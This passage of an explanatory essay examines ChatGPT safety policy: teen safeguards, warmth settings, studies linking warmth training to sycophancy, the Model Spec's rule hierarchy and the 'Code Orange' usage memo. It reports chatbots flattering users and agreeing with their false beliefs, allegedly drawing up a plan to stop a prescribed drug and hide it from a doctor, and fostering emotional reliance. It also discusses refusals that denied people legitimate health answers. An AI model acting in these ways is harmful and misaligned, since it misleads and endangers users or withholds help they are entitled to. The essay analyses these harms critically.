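Correctly identifying a teenager doesn't guarantee a safe reply either. In October 2026, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The promised safeguards weren't working as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

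Even a perfect system would not have helped Wan, 31, or Austin Gordon, 40, though it might have helped Adam Raine, 16.

### Settings for warmth and tone

Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users could choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was trying to give people what they had liked about GPT-4o without giving them the model itself. The settings replace access deference with a limited form of conversational deference. The user decides how the chatbot talks, but ideally not whether it tells the truth.

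The company also kept changing the default tone. It made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February. In March it reduced teaser-like phrases in GPT-5.3, such as "If you want…" at the end of replies. Common Sense Media had criticised ChatGPT for often ending replies with an offer to do more. The March change may have given people fewer reasons to keep talking when they had meant to stop.

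The safety of ChatGPT's warmth settings depends on whether a company can make a chatbot warmer without also making it more agreeable. No published test appears to compare ChatGPT's sycophancy at different settings.

### Can warmth be separated from sycophancy?

The strongest evidence that training a chatbot to be warm can make it less accurate comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and asked each model questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

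| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| A question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models therefore did worst in conversations like those in the GPT-4o cases, where an upset person wanted support for something untrue. They still refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, so a safety test that checked only refusals would have missed the problem.

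Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, to check whether any extra training would have done the same damage. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2's default personality through standing instructions, so if its warmth settings work the same way, they may cause fewer errors than warmth training does.

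Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies did about as much damage as the warm ones. One model's accuracy on school maths fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between casual conversations and the tests more than the warmth.

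Both findings could be right. Small models may lose some ability from almost any extra training, and the cold-reply test used larger models. Shi and colleagues' results are also weak evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any extra training, their models resisted the user's stated view on only about 4% to 6% of the test questions, so they could hardly get worse.

Another of their experiments suggests that models become less honest when they are warm in every reply. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that better matched the tests. When every reply was warm, honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points across the three models. When the tone depended on the subject, with warmth for emotional support and firmness for people seeking agreement, every model was more honest than its uniformly warm version. Shi and colleagues still found high sycophancy after every kind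 of training they tried.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. The paper's proposed explanation is the angle between two directions in which a model's internal activity can shift, one that makes its replies warmer and another that makes it comply with unsafe requests. A shift towards warmth also moves the model towards compliance in proportion to the cosine of this angle, so half of the shift carries over at 60 degrees and none at 90. The method brought the directions closer to a right angle than ordinary warmth training did in three of the four models. The explanation is incomplete, because ordinary warmth training also tended to separate the directions.

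Pulipaka and colleagues report the results most relevant to current chatbots. They scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge a user's feelings, describe those feelings accurately or respect the user's choices. They then compared ordinary instructions with instructions to put accuracy first, and with balanced instructions that asked for firmness and proportionate warmth.

| Model | Instructions | Sycophantic | Failed to respond well to the user's feelings or choices |
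|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The accuracy-first results support users' complaints that safer models had become cold, because a company can easily make a model colder by focusing only on reducing sycophancy. The balanced instructions avoided most of that coldness but allowed more sycophancy than the accuracy-first ones. Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted the balanced instructions by hand to do well on this same test, so those instructions may work less well elsewhere.

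These studies suggest that warmer chatbots tend to be more sycophantic but don't have to be. None of the studies measured attachment, though. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew sadder about leaving relationship-seeking chatbots, and an honest chatbot could have the same effect. Removing sycophancy would reduce the risk of delusions and bad advice more than the risk of dependence.

### Notice before a model is withdrawn

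OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models than the 15 days it gave for GPT-4o. In May 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and the reasoning model o3 after 90.

Giving users notice before retiring a chatbot reduces the harm of overriding their preferences, because they can save conversations, test a replacement and say goodbye. The evidence that notice reduces distress comes mainly from what users say they want, since nobody appears to have compared different notice periods.

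A notice period also extends access to the model, which is a problem if the company is withdrawing it because it is dangerous. Wan died about two weeks into GPT-4o's notice period, a day before it ended. An immediate switch might have interrupted her medication plan, or the next model might have continued it. A company could reasonably give long notice for a model that is merely outdated, and shorter notice with more support for one it considers unsafe.

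### Rules that users cannot override

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Under the spec, neither users nor outside developers can override rules at the two highest levels, called root and system. The three levels below these contain defaults. A developer can change a developer-level default, a user can change a user-level default by asking explicitly, and the context of a conversation can be enough to change a guideline-level default.

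If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse because of a hard rule. If a user asks the model to insult them as a joke, it should generally do so, because the policy against abuse is a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. OpenAI argues that defaults preserve users' freedom and that it should impose hard rules only where necessary.

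On 27 October 2025, OpenAI did add one relevant rule that users can't override, a root-level section of its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Gordon sent his last message the next day. Even an earlier rule might not have changed his conversation, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec and that training can lag behind it.

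### Should medication advice have been a hard limit?

In their complaint, Wan's family argues that OpenAI protected copyright better than it protected patients, and that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." According to IBTimes UK, they point out that the Model Spec made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule, while its guidance against giving regulated advice, which covers medical advice, had lower authority.

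The comparison shows that OpenAI could set hard limits when it wanted to, but it is less clear that the lower ranking caused the failure. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the February 2025 rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice" at developer level, which means users can't override it under OpenAI's ranking. If the rule still had that rank in January 2026, Wan should not have been able to switch it off by asking, and a day-by-day schedule for stopping a prescribed drug looks like the regulated advice it was meant to prevent. More likely, the model didn't follow the rule. Raising the rule's rank would have helped only if OpenAI had also trained and tested the model more strictly on it.

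The main argument against a hard limit is that it would also block useful answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. If a strict rule wrongly refused 1% of them, 3 million people a week would go without an answer. Some would be asking whether two drugs are dangerous together, and may have no doctor to ask that night. The 300 million figure doesn't show how many people the answers help, but it is hard to believe that most would be better off with no answer. Sam Nelson was a teenager afraid of an overdose when he received his first refusal, in 2023, and it ended the conversation.

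A narrower limit would avoid most of this drawback. A chatbot could explain side effects, interactions and the dangers of stopping suddenly, but never draw up a plan for reducing a prescribed drug without the prescriber, or encourage a patient to hide such a plan from a doctor. Very few people would lose anything valuable, and the rule would have covered the worst of what ChatGPT allegedly told Wan. Enforcing it would still require a reliable way to recognise a plan that emerges over hundreds of messages.

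### The "Code Orange" memo

A company that releases a safer model can lose users, or its managers can at least fear that it will. In October 2025, about two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

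The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions. The October version of GPT-5 was much safer in OpenAI's tests. But people whose work is judged by how much the chatbot is used each day still have a reason to restore whatever made the old model popular, including the parts that harmed people.

A month earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI had committed to a different aim. It added a section to the Model Spec called "No other objectives", in which it says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time on site". The memo doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a more useful chatbot would also attract more people. But a 5% rise in daily users would look the same whether people came back for better help or for more flattery, so outsiders can't tell which happened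 without a measure of benefit that is independent of use.

### Company policies in late 2026

OpenAI now treats older models in ChatGPT as temporary options for paying customers. It doesn't promise to keep models that people are attached to, though it still offers some versions of GPT-4o to developers. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back but doesn't give users access to it.

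OpenAI has been more cautious about adult content than it said it would be. In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that the company planned to launch this "adult mode" that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March, the company put the plan on indefinite hold to concentrate on other products. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that some executives and investors had been worried about the plan. As of September, the restrictions remained, with no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

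OpenAI says it still believes in "treating adults like adults", so the delay isn't a change of principle. It said it delayed because other work mattered more to more users, which is also a way of following preferences.

Other companies have set different limits. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a stricter limit than OpenAI's protections for teenagers. Elon Musk's xAI already allowed erotic content on its chatbot, Grok, which some places banned after people used it to make sexualised images of real people, including some who appeared to be minors. Someone who finds ChatGPT too restrained can therefore switch to a more permissive chatbot, which limits how much any one company's safeguards can achieve.
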